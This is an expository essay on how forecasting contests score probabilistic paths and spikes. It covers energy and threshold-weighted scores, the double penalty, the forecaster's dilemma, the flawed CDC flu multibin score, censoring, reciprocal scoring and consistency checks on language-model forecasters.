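Organisers who collect whole paths still lose information if they score them date by date. A US project on COVID-19 variants accepted simulated trajectories from October 2024 to June 2025. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes its six models, some of which submitted only a single estimate for each quantity and so could not be compared by energy score. *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026) follows the project's choice of scores, but calculates the energy score for each date and then averages. This tests how well a forecast captures the relationship between different variants' shares on one day, but not how one day depends on the next.

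A tournament on paths could work as follows:

1. Choose many series that are unlikely to share the same shocks, such as different diseases, conflicts and prices, and avoid overlapping periods. Thirty paths are too few to detect most errors in dependence, and a few hundred would be a reasonable aim.
2. Publish the scores, their weights and the payment rule in advance. Pay in proportion to the score, because a single prize for the winner encourages people to gamble on extreme paths.
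3. Ask models for the same large number of random paths, such as 1,000. Ask people for five to ten different curves, with a probability for each. Because a few curves can't contain every small fluctuation, announce a standard way of adding ordinary month-to-month noise to them.
4. Divide each series by its usual past variation. Otherwise a series with values in the thousands will decide the result.
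5. Use the CRPS for each date to check the levels, and the energy score to check the whole path. Add a variogram score that gives most weight to the intervals that matter, such as neighbouring months for persistence or half a cycle for waves.
6. Add one or two quantities that a decision depends on, such as the annual total or the chance of a three-month run above capacity.
7. Score a shuffled copy of each ensemble as well. Shuffling the values among the paths, separately for each date, keeps every one-date forecast the same but destroys the dependence, and would turn P into Q. If the original doesn't beat its shuffled copy, there is no evidence that the forecaster knew how the dates were connected.
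8. Calculate one average gap between two forecasters for each series, and judge the result by how much these gaps vary across series. Series that share a shock should count as one group.

The third step affects how to calculate the energy score. The simplest formula compares every path with every path, including itself, so it understates the spread of a small random ensemble. Four random paths from P would score 0.88 on average, worse than the 0.85 that Q gets with a very large ensemble. Choi and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the comparisons of a path with itself. That correction suits random draws, but people who choose their curves could exploit it by spreading them out. For example, someone who submitted exactly the two paths (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would score 0 instead of 0.71. For hand-picked curves, the organisers should keep the simple formula and weight each curve by its stated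 probability.

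## How should a forecast be scored when it gets a spike's timing slightly wrong?

Most scores for paths compare the forecast with the outcome date by date. Suppose a risk stays at 0 for ten weeks, except for a spike of 10 in week five. A forecaster predicts a spike of the right size but puts it in week six. The forecast is 10 too low in week five and 10 too high in week six, so its squared errors add up to 200. A forecast with no spike is wrong only in week five and has squared errors of only 100.

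A forecast that gets a spike's timing slightly wrong can be penalized twice, once for missing the real spike and once for predicting a spike that didn't happen. This is called the double penalty. *A new error measure for forecasts* (Haben, Ward and colleagues, 2014) shows how it affects forecasts of household electricity use. A grid operator who knows roughly when a home's demand will peak can charge a battery beforehand and draw on it at the peak. In the paper's example, a forecast with a slightly misplaced peak would still help the operator, while a flat line at the average would be useless. Yet a standard error measure gives the misplaced peak a larger error (0.99) than the flat line (0.82).

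### Why smooth curves win

A forecaster may be certain that a spike of 10 is coming but think weeks four, five and six are equally likely. Drawing the spike in week five gives an expected squared error of 133, drawing no spike gives 100, and drawing a low hump of 3.3 in each of the three weeks gives 67. The hump scores best because it is the average of the three possible paths, and the average always minimises expected squared error. With absolute error, the best choice is to draw no spike.

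The hump is an honest answer if the question is about the average for each week. But if a contest collects one curve from each person and scores it this way, people will submit humps even when they all expect a spike.

The advantage of smooth curves grows as forecasts look further ahead. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow until today's conditions no longer help to predict the outcome. Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, proves that a model trained to minimise squared error then does best by predicting the long-run average with no variation. This is because its expected error is the sum of the squared gap between the forecast's average and the true average, the forecast's variance, and a constant that the model can't change. For the eight-year cycle with unknown timing, a flat line has an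 average squared error of 0.5 a year, while a full-sized wave with guessed timing has 1.0.

Other measures of the distance between single curves generally have the same effect. Strictly proper scores for ensembles avoid it, because the best far-ahead forecast under these scores is the true long-run distribution, including its variability.

Brolly tested this on simulated turbulence, using a coarse model in which a neural network stood in for the missing small-scale motion. One version of the network learned to match single trajectories. The other also received random noise and learned from the energy score of its ensemble. After running for 100 simulated years, the single-trajectory version had lost much of its small-scale motion, and its error in how energy was spread across scales was about 15 times the other version's. Versions with noise still became unstable when trained on stretches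 shorter than two days.

The proof is about training models, and the effect is weaker for forecasts a few weeks ahead, when forecasters still have some information about timing. But a contest team that tunes its model to the contest's error measure is training it the same way.

### Asking for many paths

A forecaster who can submit several paths can express uncertainty about timing without flattening the spike. The table shows the scores if the spike comes in week five. For a single curve, the energy score is the straight-line distance between the curve and the outcome.

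| Forecast | Energy score |
|---|---|
| Spike in week four, five or six, each with a one-third chance | 4.7 |
| Single curve with a low hump in those weeks | 8.2 |
| No spike | 10.0 |
| Single curve with the spike in week six | 14.1 |

The honest ensemble now wins clearly. It also wins if the organiser adds up the CRPS for each week, scoring 6.7 while the no-spike forecast scores 10 (lower is better). Scoring ensembles is probably the most important change a contest can make, though Epicast's volunteers couldn't have used it because they each drew only one curve.

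A proper score doesn't necessarily rank wrong forecasts by how useful they are. The energy score, for example, doesn't help a forecaster whose range of dates is slightly wrong. If the spike comes in week seven, the ensemble's energy score is 9.4, barely better than predicting no spike. Its weekly CRPS is worse, at 13.3. Neither score would change if the spike came in week 20, because neither accounts for how far apart two dates are.

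### Scoring the peak itself

Scoring the peak's date directly gives a forecast some credit for a near miss. If the organiser applies the CRPS to the peak week, the same ensemble scores 1.6 when the spike comes in week seven and 14.6 when it comes in week 20. If the organiser applies the CRPS to the peak's height instead, the ensemble scores a perfect 0 in both cases, and the forecaster who predicted no spike scores 10.

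Both scores are proper under Pic and colleagues' rule for quantities calculated from a path. Other useful features are the number of peaks, the longest run above some level and the share of weeks above it. The organiser must calculate the feature for every path, as Farrow and colleagues did with Epicast's drawings, rather than for the average path, whose peak is too low. Pic and colleagues find a similar fault in a well-known method that checks rainfall maps by starting from the ensemble's average.

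A path with no spike has no obvious peak week, so the scoring rules must either assign one or score timing only through a question such as "Will there be a peak above 5 by week six?" Counting peaks requires a minimum size, or every small wobble counts as one. If a season has two waves of almost equal height, a minor data revision can move the peak from December to March. The week by which half of the season's cases have occurred is a steadier measure of timing.

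A forecast can get the best possible expected score for the peak's height even if its paths are otherwise nonsense. Scoring the peak's height and date separately also does not test whether the forecast captures any link between them. The organiser can instead score the two together with the energy score, after deciding how many weeks of error in the date are as bad as a given error in height.

An electricity contest described in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) used separate tracks for the size of each day's peak, its hour and the shape of demand around it. For the shape, the organisers divided each day's curve by its own peak, so that an error in size wouldn't count twice. They scored single forecasts, but the same three features would also work for scoring an ensemble.

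### Scoring only the disasters

People who care about spikes may be tempted to judge forecasters only on the occasions when one occurred, as public critics often do. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use 10,000 simulated cases to show why this selection misleads. Each outcome was the sum of a signal and unpredictable noise with twice the signal's variance. One forecaster knew the signal, another always forecast the long-run distribution of outcomes, and an "extremist" knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better.

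| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only the highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when only the highest outcomes are counted. Those outcomes are high partly because of noise that nobody could foresee, and the extremist's exaggeration happens to offset it. Counting only the highest outcomes also leaves out all the false alarms. A forecaster who knows in advance that scoring will work this way should therefore always predict a disaster. This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma.

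The problem is worst when events are hard to predict. If the signal is strong enough, the knowledgeable forecaster scores better even when only the extreme cases are counted. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that sorting cases by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation. This is another reason for caution when comparing COVID-19 forecasts in rising, peak and falling weeks. Sorting by the forecast is safe. For example, an organiser can examine every occasion on which someone gave a spike at least a 50% chance, because that group includes the occasions when no spike came.

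### Giving high values more weight

The last column of the table uses a safer way to focus on extremes. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the Brier scores for thresholds that matter, such as those above a hospital's capacity, whereas the ordinary CRPS combines the scores for all thresholds. To calculate it, the organiser raises every value below capacity to capacity, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculates the CRPS as usual. If capacity is 5, a forecast of 1 and an outcome of 3 both become 5, so the error disappears. With the same outcome, a forecast of 10 is a false alarm and still counts as an error of 5.

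A rival method, outcome weighting, scores a forecast only when the outcome is above the threshold, and uses only the part of the forecast above it. This is also proper, but two forecasters who give a disaster a 1% chance and a 50% chance get the same score if they agree on how bad it would be. The method also fails if no path in the ensemble crosses the threshold. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) recommends threshold weighting or a closely related method for high-impact weather, mainly because of this second problem.

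Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, extend threshold weighting to the energy and variogram scores. This lets organisers emphasise paths in which several moderately bad weeks add up to a disaster. A weight on a single date determines how forecasts and outcomes are transformed before scoring, but a weight on whole paths doesn't, so organisers have to choose that transformation themselves.

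Threshold weighting prevents quiet weeks from dominating the result, but it doesn't remove the double penalty. With a threshold of 5, the forecast that puts the spike in week six instead of week five has an error of 5 in each of those weeks, while the forecast of no spike has an error of 5 only in week five. Ignoring ordinary values also discards evidence. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the unweighted logarithmic score was much better than the weighted scores at detecting a wrong forecast when the threshold was extreme.

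### Distances that stretch time

Some error measures deal with timing directly. Dynamic time warping, which engineers developed for tasks such as speech recognition, can match one week of a curve with several consecutive weeks of another, as long as the weeks stay in order. It then adds up the differences between matched weeks, so a spike in week five of one curve can match an equal spike in week six of the other without adding any error.

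Unless the organiser limits the stretching, a method that stretches time to align the forecast with the outcome also treats a one-week spike of 10 and a four-week plateau of 10 as a match, which is a serious fault for a hospital. Haben and colleagues also object that the method penalises getting the number of peaks wrong too lightly. They propose reordering the forecast's values to fit the outcome as well as possible, with a limit on how far each value may move. In their example, allowing moves of up to two steps cuts the error of a slightly misplaced peak from 0.99 to 0.48, while the flat line's error stays at 0.82 and that of a peak in completely the wrong place stays at 1.00.

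These measures may be useful for describing errors, but they can make a contest improper. If values can move by one week without penalty, the forecaster who thinks weeks four, five and six are equally likely can announce week five with certainty and get an error of 0 whichever of those weeks the spike falls in. Asking for an ensemble doesn't fix this. If the organiser uses this distance, based on absolute errors, in the formula for the energy score, the honest ensemble has an expected score of 2.2, while the falsely certain forecast still has 0.

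According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the formula gives a proper score for any distance that is "conditionally negative definite". Roughly, this means that every path can be represented as a point in space so that the squared straight-line distance between two points equals the distance between their paths. The measure here fails this condition. The paths that spike in weeks four and five are zero apart, so they must be the same point, and so must the paths that spike in weeks five and six. The paths that spike in weeks four and six would then also have to be the same point, but the distance between them is 20.

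Some smoothed versions of time warping can meet the mathematical requirement for a proper score. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) proves that one such version gives a similarity measure that meets it under certain conditions. Ordinary time warping offers no such guarantee, so an organiser would have to check the exact version used.

### The flu score that rewarded false certainty

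The CDC's flu contests had this loophole for several years. Until the 2018/19 season, the organisers added the probabilities that a forecast gave to the true peak week and the weeks on either side, then took the logarithm of the total. For the percentage of patients with flu-like symptoms, they added the probabilities for all values within half a percentage point of the true one. They wanted to credit forecasts that were accurate enough for practical purposes.

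*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) gives an example in which a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely in weeks three, four and five. An honest forecast scores log(1) = 0 if the peak comes in week four and log(2/3) = −0.41 if it comes in week three or five, for an average of −0.27. Putting 100% on week four scores 0 in all three cases. Higher scores are better, so the forecaster gets a better score by hiding uncertainty.

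The forecast with the best expected score can even favour a different week from the one the forecaster thinks most likely. Someone who believes week two has a 60% chance, with the rest spread over weeks three to six, does best by reporting about a 91% chance for week three. Bracher also altered the national forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos had submitted for 2016/17 to exploit the scoring rule. The altered versions had better average scores on all seven quantities in the contest, though some had many gaps and spikes that would have confused a health official. He strongly doubts that anyone cheated on purpose, but teams that tune their models to the contest score could end up producing such forecasts without noticing.

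From 2019/20 the contest counted only the probability given to the correct week or range, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. It still replaced any score below −10 with −10, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out is also improper. This flaw is tiny, because reporting zero improves a forecaster's expected score only for outcomes with less than about a one in 8,000 chance. According to *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), the CDC and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub later moved to the interval score, which penalises wide ranges and outcomes outside them.

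### Near misses without the loophole

The flu organisers could have scored the peak week with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which gives credit for near misses without rewarding forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. In Bracher's example, the honest forecast has an expected CRPS penalty of 0.44, compared with 0.67 for a forecast that is certain of week four.

A simple option for whole paths is to score running totals instead of weekly values. The table shows the summed squared errors for single curves over the ten weeks, with the real spike in week five.

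| Forecast | Weekly values | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Spike one week late | 200 | 100 |
| Spike two weeks late | 200 | 200 |
| Spike three weeks late | 200 | 300 |
| No spike | 100 | 600 |

With running totals, the error grows with the delay and is largest when the forecast misses the spike altogether. Subtraction recovers the weekly values from the totals, so Pic and colleagues' result implies that the energy score of the totals is still strictly proper. The organiser still needs ensembles, because scoring a single curve by squared error rewards forecasting the average. An error in the size of an early wave also carries over into every later week's total, so it makes sense to restart the count each season.

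Scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale can reduce the extra weight that large outbreaks get. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) considers this and other transformations. Taking logarithms rewards forecasts that get the growth rate right. If cases grow by 30% a week and a forecaster expects 20%, the forecast is 27% too low after four weeks. On a logarithmic scale, that error is the same whether the outbreak began with 100 cases or 10,000, whereas on the ordinary scale it is 100 times as large for the bigger outbreak. The early weeks of a wave, when a warning is most useful, therefore count for more. Series with zeros need a small constant added before taking logarithms, and a forecast that puts a spike too late is still penalized twice, once when the spike happens and again when it was predicted.

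## Can a forecast of the risk itself ever be checked?

The scores for paths and spikes compare a forecast with a measured series, such as weekly cases. No such series exists for a hazard rate. At the end of a year, people know whether the event happened, but not whether its probability was 1% or 5%.

### Adding up the quiet years

Organisers can still score a hazard forecast from events alone. The forecast receives log(1 − hazard) for each year without the event and log(hazard) for the year in which the event happens, after which scoring stops. The total is the logarithmic score without its minus sign, so higher is better.

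The table applies this score, with natural logarithms, to forecast A (5% every year) and forecast B (34% in year five, 1% in every other year). The last column shows the larger of the two forecasts' probabilities for the whole record divided by the smaller.

| What happens | A | B | Which forecast it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in ten years | −0.513 | −0.506 | B, by 1.007 to one |
| The event comes in year five | −3.20 | −1.12 | B, by 8 to one |
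| The event comes in year three | −3.10 | −4.63 | A, by 4.6 to one |

Both forecasts give ten quiet years a probability of about 60%, so the most likely outcome does the least to tell them apart. The ranking also depends on when the organiser compares them. After five quiet years A leads by 1.2 to one, because the year B forecast as dangerous has passed without an event. After five more quiet years that lead is gone.

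Quiet years provide even less evidence about the risk of rarer events. In the 2022 extinction tournament, the median estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. These estimates imply a 99.62% and a 97% chance that AI does not cause extinction by then. That outcome would therefore favor the superforecasters' estimate by a ratio of only 1.03 to one, which would do little to settle an eightfold disagreement.

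The choice of score matters more at such low probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a 0.1% chance, roughly what a model gave for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 0% can expect a better Brier score than anyone who says more than 0.2%. The logarithmic score depends on ratios between probabilities, and its penalty for saying 0% is infinite if the earthquake happens. Penalizing that mistake heavily is probably the better priority for a catastrophe, although a single event can then determine the whole ranking.

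### Pooling many places

Earthquake forecasters get more evidence by dividing a region into small squares, forecasting each one and averaging the scores. Suppose the true chance of an earthquake in a square over five years is 0.1%, and a rival forecast says 0.2%. By Serafini and colleagues' formulas, the average gap in the logarithmic score reaches twice its typical sampling error after about 20,000 independent squares, around 20 of them with an earthquake. They recommend putting a confidence interval around the gap and allowing "no preference" as a result. They also prove that a score used in earthquake contests, which treats forecasts as bets against each other for a shared pot, is generally improper.

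If A is right, following one risk for ten years gives A an average lead of about 0.5 over B in total score. Pooling ten such risks would raise the average lead to 5, which corresponds to odds of 150 to one. Fewer risks are needed when the forecasts differ more. The risks have to be independent, though. Ten factories that open at different times provide ten tests of B's spike if year five means the fifth year after each one opens. But if year five means 2031 for all of them, a shock that hits all ten that year is closer to one test.

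A good pooled score is evidence about how well a forecaster's method works across a group of cases. It supports a forecast for a new case only if that case resembles the others, and nobody has a set of comparable civilisations that have built advanced AI.

### When nobody is left to settle the score

Most contests end before every event has happened, which statisticians call right-censoring. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end. In such cases, the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the forecast probability that the event happens after the end date, which equals the sum of the yearly scores for the years without the event. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this score is proper and that several other common scores for survival forecasts are not.

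*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other scores, including the CRPS and the energy score. It also shows that the scores can identify the right forecast only for the period that somebody might observe. Two forecasters who agree up to year ten get the same score from a ten-year contest, even if one expects safety after that and the other expects a 50% hazard every year.

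Their proof also assumes that, given what the forecasters were told, the reason the contest stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. A fixed closing date meets this condition. A sponsor who withdraws whenever war looks likely would break it, because the contest would tend to stop just before wars, making the lowest forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Extinction is the extreme case, because it leaves nobody to score the forecast. If humanity survives, someone who believes the risk of extinction is 10% gets a log score of −0.105 for saying so, but would get a perfect 0 for saying there was no risk. The infinite penalty for saying there was no risk applies only if humanity goes extinct, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should always say there is no risk.

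Nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction, so the organisers of a forecasting exercise can instead ask about a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. But this doesn't check forecasters' estimates of the share of such catastrophes that would end in extinction.

### Predicting the other forecasters

If the outcome won't be known in time to score a forecast, it might be possible to score it against other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting forecasters with strong records into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If the groups can't communicate and each expects the other to work hard and honestly, the best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer, because the other group should reach the same one.

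Other strategies can also be stable. In the paper's example, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changes their answer while the others keep theirs loses the prize. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person will do the careful modelling regardless, and expects such modelling to lead everyone to the same answer.

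The method also discourages people from using information that the others lack. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, a second competed for prizes based on how close their answers were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. The numbers are standardised errors for the typical participant, so lower is better.

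| Reward based on | Best guess | Full range of percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting reality for best guesses and slightly less well for ranges. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the experiment was closer to scoring people against a good proxy for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. The answers were also known within a month. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will work hard to match a well-informed panel, but very weak evidence that two panels predicting each other would find the truth about 2070.

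A second study used two groups of a dozen skilled forecasters each to estimate how American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The groups largely agreed, but nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concedes that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions. If both groups have read the same reports, they may predict that a danger will peak in the same wrong decade. A forecaster who privately expects a 34% spike in year five, but thinks the others expect a flat 5%, should report the flat 5%.

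The extinction tournament also rewarded people for predicting each other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. That would support the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting others' views were also better at predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown this. People with views close to the median may instead find the median easier to guess.

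*ForecastBench* (2024), a continuing test of AI forecasters, uses a related method for questions from prediction platforms. Until a question is resolved, it scores each model by how far its forecast is from the human crowd's forecast on the previous day. This is reasonable because crowd forecasts become more accurate as the deadline approaches, but a forecast for 2070 is still too far from its deadline to have improved in this way. No one seems to have tested two groups predicting each other's forecasts over decades, and a useful test would take that long to run.

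### Counting near misses

Precursors, such as near misses, are smaller or earlier events that often come before a catastrophe. They happen often enough for people to count them, but the hazard also depends on how often a precursor turns into a catastrophe. With 20 serious incidents a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of escalating, the hazard is about 2% a year.

Ten years would bring around 200 incidents, plenty to check the forecast of 20 a year. If none escalates, the record favours an escalation probability of one in 1,000 over one in 100 by about 6 to 1. It favours one in 10,000 over one in 1,000 by only 1.2 to 1, although the hazard is ten times lower at one in 10,000.

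This uncertainty can be large even with a long record of smaller events, as it is for solar storms. The forecasting group Samotsvety compared estimates of the chance, per decade, of a storm as large as the one in 1859. Fitting a curve to the sizes of recent storms gives 0.7%, while a simple rule based on the 165 years since the last such storm gives 11.3%. The first method assumes that ordinary storms reveal a lot about extreme ones. It also implies an 11% chance of seeing a storm that large in 165 years, which makes the 1859 storm mildly surprising.

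Samotsvety then had to estimate the chance that such a storm would kill a million people within a year, and could only narrow it to between one in 10,000 and one in ten. More data on storms would hardly improve this estimate, because it depends on power grids and how people cope without them.

Precursors are useful for checking the later part of a path if the forecaster says in advance how they should change. Someone who expects AI risk to peak in the 2040s might predict that serious incidents will double by 2032. The forecast loses support if they don't, but even if they do, the peak could still not come, perhaps because the incidents prompted governments to act. Karger and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how quickly the link between early indicators and long-run outcomes weakens.

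### Does accuracy now predict accuracy later?

The first year or two of a path can be checked directly, which is why Sarma and colleagues recommend contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. They call extending the results to long-range questions an open problem.

The extinction tournament provides some evidence, since 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. Accurate forecasters were as divided about the risk by 2100 as inaccurate ones. So far, these results give no reason to prefer the higher estimates or the lower ones. They don't prove that short-run accuracy is useless for judging long-run forecasts, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

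On AI alone, the experts did better, giving an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but the questions were only about how capable AI would become, and the two groups may also disagree about whether capable AI would be dangerous. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Neither rule can predict a turning point, so a method can score well in the short run even if it cannot predict when a risk will peak.

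Repeated forecasts allow a better check. Suppose that every January a forecaster gives a 1% hazard for the coming year and 34% for the year after. Over ten quiet years, the one-year forecasts get a total log score of −0.10, which looks excellent, while the nine forecasts for the year after get −3.74. Only scoring each lead time separately reveals that the forecaster keeps predicting a rise in risk that doesn't arrive. The same check works for a predicted spike that is always ten years away, but the first forecast of the spike can't be scored for at least ten years.

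Testing today's language models on old questions can't shorten the wait for outcomes. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* explains that a model asked to forecast the past decade has already learned what happened.

### Do the answers fit together?

We can check whether forecasts are logically consistent on the day they are made, however distant the deadline. A forecaster who gives an event a 12% chance by 2035 and a 10% chance by 2040 has implied a negative hazard between those years, which is impossible. In the tree about AI incidents, the conditional answers imply a 36% chance of strict rules overall. A forecaster who gives those answers but says 50% when asked directly has to change at least one number to be consistent.

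Researchers have studied such checks mostly in language models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten of them to a range of models. Inconsistency between conditional and unconditional answers had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles, so less consistent models tended to be less accurate. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100% was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. Part of the link exists because better models do better at both tasks.

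In some tests, making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise those forecasts together.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that a broader event is at least as likely |
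|---|---|---|
| Revision using the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. A contradiction shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. For the dates above, either raising the 2040 figure to 12% or lowering the 2035 figure to 10% would remove the contradiction, but the two changes imply different paths for the risk.

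Studies disagree about how often current models fail these tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on outcomes of the same event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) finds that models generally break the rules of probability when they update their beliefs, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code.

Forecasts can also be implausible without breaking any rule. In an example from FutureSearch, a forecaster gives an 8% chance that Russia invades another European country besides Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Together these imply that if Russia invades such a country, it will almost certainly invade Austria. FutureSearch had a model find and repair such implausible combinations in the forecasts of nine AI agents. Agents whose forecasts needed smaller repairs were generally more accurate, with a rank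 correlation of 0.85. The repairs improved the accuracy of all nine agents, and the improvement was statistically significant for four.

FutureSearch considers consistency the best signal available for questions too distant to grade. It may be, but the evidence comes from questions that were answered within weeks or months. The repairs also depend on a model's sense of what is plausible, which may be worse for a world thirty years away. Forecasts A and B both pass every logical check, but their estimates of the danger in year five differ almost sevenfold.
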